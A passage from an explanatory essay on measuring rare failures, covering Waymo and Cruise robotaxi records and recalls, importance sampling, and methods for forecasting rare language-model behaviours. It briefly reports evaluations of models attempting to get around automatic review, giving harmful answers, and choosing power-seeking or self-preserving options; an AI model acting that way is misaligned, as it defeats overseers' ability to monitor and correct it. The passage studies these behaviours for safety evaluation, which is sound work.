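The rule of three also requires p to be the same in every mile, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because each version alone would have too little data. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo replaces its software much more often than that.

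Miles driven by older versions are still some evidence about a new version, since it presumably drives much like the last one in most situations. But the rule of three can't be used to work out how much weight to give those miles. An update can make a car better at almost everything and introduce one new fault, as happened in 2025 with the way Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

When driverless taxis enter a new city, they may not have driven enough miles there to show whether they are safer than people. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on their serious-injury crash rate of 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, while Waymo's estimate for human drivers there is 0.22. Based on the Atlanta record alone, the cars could still be worse than people. In Los Angeles, the cars had no such crashes in 67.1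 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. Anyone who is confident about Atlanta is mostly relying on results from other cities, which is reasonable if its streets are similar enough.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, and Waymo has plenty of data on them. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were also in 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

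The table shows the main types of injury crash. The second column shows the number of these crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crash type | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
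| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These are very large effects, and they come from real streets with pedestrians. Many of the situations there are rare for any one driver, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week encounters them regularly. If the fleet handled them badly, its crash rate would be noticeably higher.

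The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human airbag and serious-injury figures this way, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

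The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers drive. The human crash rate also varies a lot between cities, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city, which is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles.

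The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a big difference. However, Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and sets a crash aside as "unknown" if it can't get one. Because the count is so low, a few missing reports could noticeably affect the result.

Waymo did most of this analysis itself, but outsiders can check it because the crash reports are public, and the methods have been peer reviewed. Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. Waymo describes a study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the better safety features of newer cars explain little of the gap.

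Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars cause less harm than average drivers on these streets. Much of the outside criticism of Waymo concerns behaviour that the comparison excludes because it happened on freeways or without a crash.

### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

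Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the rule depended on the car having located the other person, which it had not done here. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a crash like this. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update with a public report to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

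In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise's cars would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

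### School buses and a repair that came up short

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or nearly stopped, and then drove past before the bus had finished.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no trouble with school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The designers had assumed that moving out of a bus's way would never conflict with stopping for it.

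The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they now give priority to staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That can be true even though the cars were passing school buses while children got on and off. School buses are a small share of what the cars encounter, and none of these incidents ended in a crash, so the fault did not affect the crash rate.

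The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by then. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet, because the rollout took another 12 days.

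On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automated cars. But the car had been right to stop, and the assistant, who was supposed to make it safer, overruled that decision.

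On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour a lot and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo's statement also doesn't give the number of buses the cars met, which is needed to apply the rule of three.

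### Floods and closed freeways

The school-bus fault came with an update, but other weaknesses seem to have been there for years. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022. On the day of the incident, Waymo started keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This made the situation rarer but did not enable the cars to handle it, and a permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

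Waymo's cars have had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled its fleet in June 2026 after several cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The cars returned to freeways that summer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of them then entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, near San Francisco, on separate occasions. In November, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

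Waymo's crash comparison covers only ordinary streets, because it has driven relatively few miles on freeways. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore almost no evidence of whether its cars can recognise a closed freeway lane at speed.

Another recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car could evidently follow hand signals, but had trouble when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 6 November.

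### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

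According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Cars sat at dark junctions waiting for answers and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking or recalling the rest of the cars.

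Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not go on without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving away by itself. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. (SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but there were only 829 in the area, so it has evidently counted stops as cars.)

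SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

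The cars mostly handled dark traffic signals correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The assumption that an assistant would always be free to answer quickly proved wrong. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

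Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals, so they request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. The change is probably still worthwhile, because the cars had handled most crossings well and human checks can be wrong.

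### Why the failures came all at once

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, eight cars need help at a typical moment and more than 20 almost never do, so 20 assistants are enough. If instead all the cars need help during the same 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but 20 assistants would leave 780 cars waiting. A company that looked only at the average number of requests could not tell these two fleets apart.

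The power cut was somewhere in between. Hundreds of cars with the same software and the same pool of assistants met the same condition on the same evening. Each car that stopped also made things worse for the others. In a post for Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

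Shared conditions also undermine the rule of three. If trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group, then n trials are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Imagine that all 7,000 crossings had gone perfectly. If they were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/7,000, or 0.04%. But they all took place in one power cut. With a correlation of just 0.05, they would be worth about 20 independent crossings, and the upper bound would be about 15%. The 0.05 is only for illustration, since nobody has published the real correlation.

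For some questions, such as whether a large power cut will overwhelm the assistants, the right unit is the power cut rather than the crossing. Counted that way, 20 December was one trial, and the fleet failed it. Even if Waymo's cars get through the next ten such power cuts without trouble, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure in the one after that will still be about 26%.

Ordinary crashes are less of a problem, because a crash in Phoenix doesn't usually make one in Austin more likely. Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, which is a fair approximation while the software works as intended. It would not hold if an update introduced a dangerous fault into every car at once, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same fault at the same time. The school-bus release reached the whole fleet, and it was fortunate that nobody was hurt.

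A shared system makes repairs faster. Waymo changed where its whole fleet could drive on the day of the flood, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver in a city overnight. But the harm from correlated failures can grow faster than the number of cars. An ambulance can go around one stalled taxi, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stalled cars during an earthquake or a fire, when clear streets matter most.

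### Scenario tests and incident reports

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety. According to GlobalSpec, they suggested alternatives including simulation and scenario tests, in which evaluators create a particular situation instead of waiting for it to occur.

Waymo reconstructed fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results provide evidence about deaths that 271 million miles of driving can't. But the test only covers situations in which human drivers fail, so it misses failures specific to driverless cars, such as blocking an ambulance while waiting for someone in another state to confirm that a traffic light is off.

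In a test of the power cut, a single car at one dark junction would probably have passed. To find the problem, Waymo would have needed to simulate hundreds of cars sending requests to a realistic number of assistants. A test of the school-bus repair should also include an assistant who gives the wrong answer. These tests are easy to propose now because the incidents have already happened. Developers can use simulation to search for failures that nobody has listed, but they still have to decide what to simulate.

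Many of these scenarios come to light through incident reports. NHTSA can demand far more detail than a crash rate contains. In one investigation, it asked Waymo for all video from 30 seconds before contact to the end of the crash. The account of the January school-bus incident gives the exact question the car sent and the answer it got. Without those details, the obvious guess would have been that the update hadn't worked.

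However, incident reports rarely include how often a car handled the same situation correctly. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a far higher failure rate if Waymo's cars had met 50 stopped buses there than if they had met 50,000. Reports also depend on somebody noticing the mistake. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, but most construction zones presumably have nothing similar. Reports depend on the company's honesty too. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report on the San Francisco collision. The report left out the dragging.

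Regulators could fix part of this by asking for the number of encounters as well as failures. Waymo normally keeps its stoppage figures confidential, but made an exception for the power cut. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there are for each remote assistant. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can work out how large a power cut the fleet could handle today.

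## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Nobody can stage fatal crashes on real streets, but in a simulator an agent can fail millions of times without hurting anyone. Even there, random trials become impractical when failures are rare enough. If an agent fails in a small fraction p of cases, the standard error of the failure rate measured over n random trials is about √(p/n). As a share of p, that is

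relative error = 1/√(n × p)

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p trials, enough to see about 100 failures. For a failure that happens once in a million cases, that means 100 million trials. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that the control policy of Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 0.036% of runs. At that rate, seeing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

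A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, three million trials without a failure suggest that the rate is at most one in a million, but they can't show whether it is one in two million or one in a billion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports attempts to get around automatic review in 0.0% of samples. A model that tried this once in 100,000 samples could easily get the same result in a test of a few thousand. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that evaluations might use thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times daily.

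### Importance sampling

Evaluators can save trials by testing hard cases more often than they occur in use, then correcting for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let t(x) be the true probability of case x, meaning how often it comes up in use, and let f(x) be the agent's chance of failing in it. The failure rate is

p = the sum of t(x) × f(x) over all cases

Now choose a different distribution, s(x), for the test. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(x) changes nothing:

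p = the sum of s(x) × [t(x)/s(x)] × f(x) over all cases

The agent's failure rate in real use equals the average of [t(x)/s(x)] × f(x) over cases drawn from s, where t(x) is the probability of case x in real use, s(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails on it. To estimate this rate, the evaluator draws n cases from s, runs the agent on each, adds up t(x)/s(x) for the failures and divides by n. If a case is 500 times as common in the test as in real use, a failure in it counts for 1/500. The estimate is right on average for any s that gives some probability to every case in which the agent can fail.

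Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy, and a car crashes on 1% of icy trips and never on others. Its true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. An evaluator can make half of the test trips icy and weight each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra ice. In 20,000 trips, about 10,000 are icy and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.002/20,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. The relative error of such an estimate is about 10%. Random testing would need 10 million trips, 500 times as many, to be as precise.

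This works so well only because the evaluator guessed correctly where the failures were. Suppose the car also has a fault unrelated to ice that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in 100,000. The true rate is now about two in 100,000. About nine times out of ten, the 10,000 ordinary test trips will include no such crash, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The rest of the time, a single crash on an ordinary trip, with a weight of about 2, will make the estimate more than five times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually runs the test once.

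Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They warn that the weights in a test can look reassuringly similar even when coverage is bad, because the test seldom draws the failures that would reveal the problem.

A common safeguard is to keep some ordinary cases in the test. If a share α of the cases comes from a failure-seeking distribution and the rest from the true one, then s(x) is at least (1 − α) × t(x), so the weight t(x)/s(x) can't exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit is 2 when α is 0.5 and 100 when α is 0.99. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive an upper bound on a rare failure probability at a chosen confidence level. The mixture limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make such failures easier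 to find.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A neural network can fail in situations that look quite ordinary, so an engineer might not anticipate them as easily as an obvious hazard like ice. A good agent also fails too rarely to supply many examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got their examples from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed much more often and whose failures had already been recorded during training. They used this data to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the chance that the agent will fail, given the starting conditions of an episode.

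To find a failure, they ran the agent on starting conditions the predictor rated as dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, they used the ratings to decide how often to draw each starting condition, then weighted the failures as in the icy-road example. Because the weights correct for the choice of cases, a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Researchers at DeepMind tested this method on an agent that drove a simulated car and another that controlled a simulated humanoid body. Finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. DeepMind (2019) says the method can find failures in minutes that would otherwise take days to uncover or go undetected.

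Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer episodes for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These savings are smaller than those for finding a failure, probably because a single failure proves that a weakness exists, as the adversary showed with KataGo, whereas an estimate has to account for every way of failing in proportion to how often it happens.

Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents. Of the 50 policies that Uesato and colleagues compared, 36 never failed under random testing, so its results could not distinguish among those 36.

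Predicting a strong version's failures from those of weaker versions depends on the two failing in related ways. That is plausible for a humanoid robot that gradually gets better at keeping its balance, but much less so when an update introduces a new fault. Waymo's cars had no trouble with school buses until the August 2025 release, so data from earlier versions would have given a predictor no basis for rating school buses as dangerous.

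### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Later work has extended these methods to language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Low probability estimation in language models* studies a deliberately simple setting in which the model always produces its most likely next token (a word or part of one), so only the input is random. Importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity and so doesn't need an example of the failure.

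In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on school maths problems. They made about 100,000 variants of each problem by changing its names and numbers. The failures clustered heavily. For example, in a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

The cross-entropy method exploits this clustering. It starts with random variants, identifies which values appear in the failures, samples those values more often, and repeats. In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. For a different model and problem, it needed about 4 to 16 times as many, depending on how many answers the model voted over.

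Models that all scored above 99.9% differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4. However, the method needs some failures to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem for which they found too few. Their results therefore don't cover the rarest failures.

A language model can also answer the same query correctly 99,999 times and then fail, because it normally samples each token from a set of probabilities. Researchers can't measure how often it fails on a given query by choosing harder queries, so they sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, computing both probabilities token by token.

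*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely token, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request. They also made copies of a model that were more likely to fail, by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers. Using these copies for importance sampling, they could match estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

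Yang and colleagues changed the copy's weights instead, and tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even after counting the computation needed to train the copy. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough to tell one in ten million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

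Reichherzer and colleagues measured failures where they are common and extrapolated to where they are rare. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. A sample of 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures from either the original model or the fine-tuned one, so it was too small to show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Random sampling took a few hundred thousand attempts to answer that question.

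Their method reverses the changes that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, then keeps going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are frequent. In one illustration, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at that point. The researchers then extrapolate the logarithm of the failure rate back to the fine-tuned model along a straight line. They get the slope from the token probabilities of the failed outputs, which show how quickly each output becomes less likely as the model moves back towards its fine-tuned state. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct measurement, but nothing guarantees that the line stays straight.

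These experiments used fairly small models. The methods for rare outputs also need the model's parameters or its full token probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. On long agent tasks, small differences between the original and the copy accumulate, because the weight of an output is a product over all its tokens. If the original gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the copy did, the weight would be about 21,000 instead of 1, and a few weights that large can dominate the estimate.

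### Forecasting the worst query at deployment scale

Even when an evaluation produces no failures, some of its queries come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures across many more queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It aims to predict the highest elicitation probability among n queries in deployment from the highest ones in a small sample.

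The forecast assumes that the worst query's elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 will have one of about 10^−1.78, or one in 60. So even if the worst query in an evaluation of 1,000 fails only one time in 10,000, a larger set may contain a query that fails far more often.

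In symbols, a query with elicitation probability p gets the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, shows that the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line:

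log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation (a is negative), and solve for the score at a larger n:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). (The paper's version of the previous equation has the wrong sign in front of b.) The researchers justify the Gumbel assumption partly by a loose analogy with how language models improve with more training. The better argument is that the highest scores in their data mostly fall close to a straight line.

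For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers calculated, without sampling any answers, the probability that Claude models would reply with one specific harmful sentence. They then made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on a much larger set. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

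| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error in the probability was below 0.02, so most of these big misses involved tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is safer, because a developer who gets too low a forecast may release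 an unsafe model.

One fixed sentence only roughly represents a harmful answer, so in a smaller test the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. In another test, they varied the instructions that set up a model as, say, a health or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 for the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those on which no instruction in the evaluation had made the bad choice the more likely one.

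The largest deployment in these tests had 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions, but nobody has checked, and extrapolating that far from a line fitted to ten points could produce large errors.

Importance sampling can replace the crude stand-in, as Jones and colleagues suggested. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate a probability of harm for each query in an evaluation set, then predicted the worst case among unseen queries. If a share F of queries has a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. When one query in 10,000 exceeds it, the chance for 10,000 queries is about 63%. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They randomly split a set of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so most of the unseen queries were rewordings of requests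 in the evaluation set.

### Averages, percentiles and worst cases

With any method, the evaluator has to decide which number to report. The table shows invented scores, out of 100, for three agents on the same 20 tasks. Each agent's 10th percentile is the second-lowest of its 20 scores.

| Agent | Scores | Average | 10th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 on 17 tasks, 40 on three | 89.3 | 40 | 40 |
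| B | 88 on 19 tasks, 10 on one | 84.1 | 88 | 10 |
| C | 80 on ten tasks, 70 on ten | 75.0 | 70 | 70 |

Agent A has the best average, B the best 10th percentile and C the best worst case. The average is a sensible guide if good work on one task makes up for bad work on another, as it might for an agent that sorts photographs, but not if a score of 40 means the agent deleted a database.

The 10th percentile reveals A's three weak tasks but doesn't reflect how low the scores below it are. B's lowest score could fall from 10 to zero without changing B's 10th percentile. Averaging the lowest 10% of scores would include that score, giving 40 for A, 49 for B and 70 for C.

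The worst score reflects the most serious failure in the test, but it depends on the number of tasks, since adding tasks can lower it but never raise it. An agent whose worst score is 35 on 2,000 tasks is probably more dependable than one whose worst score is 40 on 20 tasks. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the worst case for a given number of queries, so that the worst of n queries is roughly the 1-in-n percentile. With one run per task, the lowest score may also be partly bad luck, so it makes sense to rerun the lowest-scoring tasks before drawing conclusions from them.

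Estimating a lower percentile also takes more data. Twenty tasks can't show how an agent does on the worst one in 1,000 tasks, unless the evaluator extrapolates or deliberately samples hard tasks.

### Cases with no probability

All of these estimates assume that someone has specified which cases can occur and how often. In importance sampling, t(x) is that distribution. If t(x) is zero for some kind of event, its weight t(x)/s(x) is also zero, so the agent's failures on such events add nothing to the estimate even when the test includes them. A simulator that gives every car an assistant who answers at once assigns zero probability to what happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and more runs would not change that.

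Uesato and colleagues tested their agents only on cases from the training distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building the evaluation set from past queries or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it.

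Fairly small differences in wording can greatly change a model's estimated chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for the original wording could therefore mislead a developer whose users phrase things differently.

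The formula from the Dota example shows how much a missing kind of event can matter. Suppose an evaluator has measured exactly how often an agent fails in familiar cases, and the rate is one in a billion. If one case in a million is of a kind the evaluator left out, and the agent fails in 20% of those, its overall failure rate is about 2 × 10^−7, or 200 times the estimate. To correct the estimate, the evaluator would need to know how often the omitted events happen. Logs and incident reports can give a rough idea of that, but only for events that someone has already noticed.

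## When familiar tests do predict new ones

Most of the cases so far involve misleadingly good scores, partly because researchers and journalists look for surprising failures. But good performance often carries over to new situations. After beating the world champions, OpenAI Five beat nearly every team in the Arena. Waymo's cars have had low rates of injury crashes in every city for which the company gives figures. To find out how typical this is, researchers have tested many systems on familiar and unfamiliar material.

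### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 image-classification models and tested each on images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. They then plotted each model as a dot, with one accuracy on each axis.

The dots often fell very close to a line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new images that the line accounts for.

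| Familiar images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | a new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, from another photo collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | a new set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
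| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

On the CIFAR-10 photos, methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more images, moved it along that line.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let z(a) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share a of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The relation is then

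z(new accuracy) = m × z(familiar accuracy) + c

If m is 1 and c is −0.5, three models with familiar accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% will score about 78%, 87% and 97% on the new images. Their order stays the same, but all three do worse. In the real data, too, the line generally differed from y = x, where both accuracies are equal. So familiar scores can predict very well which model will do better on new images but still be a poor guide to its accuracy there. Predicting that accuracy requires testing at least a few models on the new images to fit m and c.

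Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, relay Mania and Sra's explanation of why the order of models holds up so well on new tests. (ID and OOD stand for in and out of distribution.) Many new test sets contain much the same kinds of case as the old ones, in similar proportions, and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. If the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong, the stronger one will do at least as well on any mix of those cases.

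### When a higher score means a worse model

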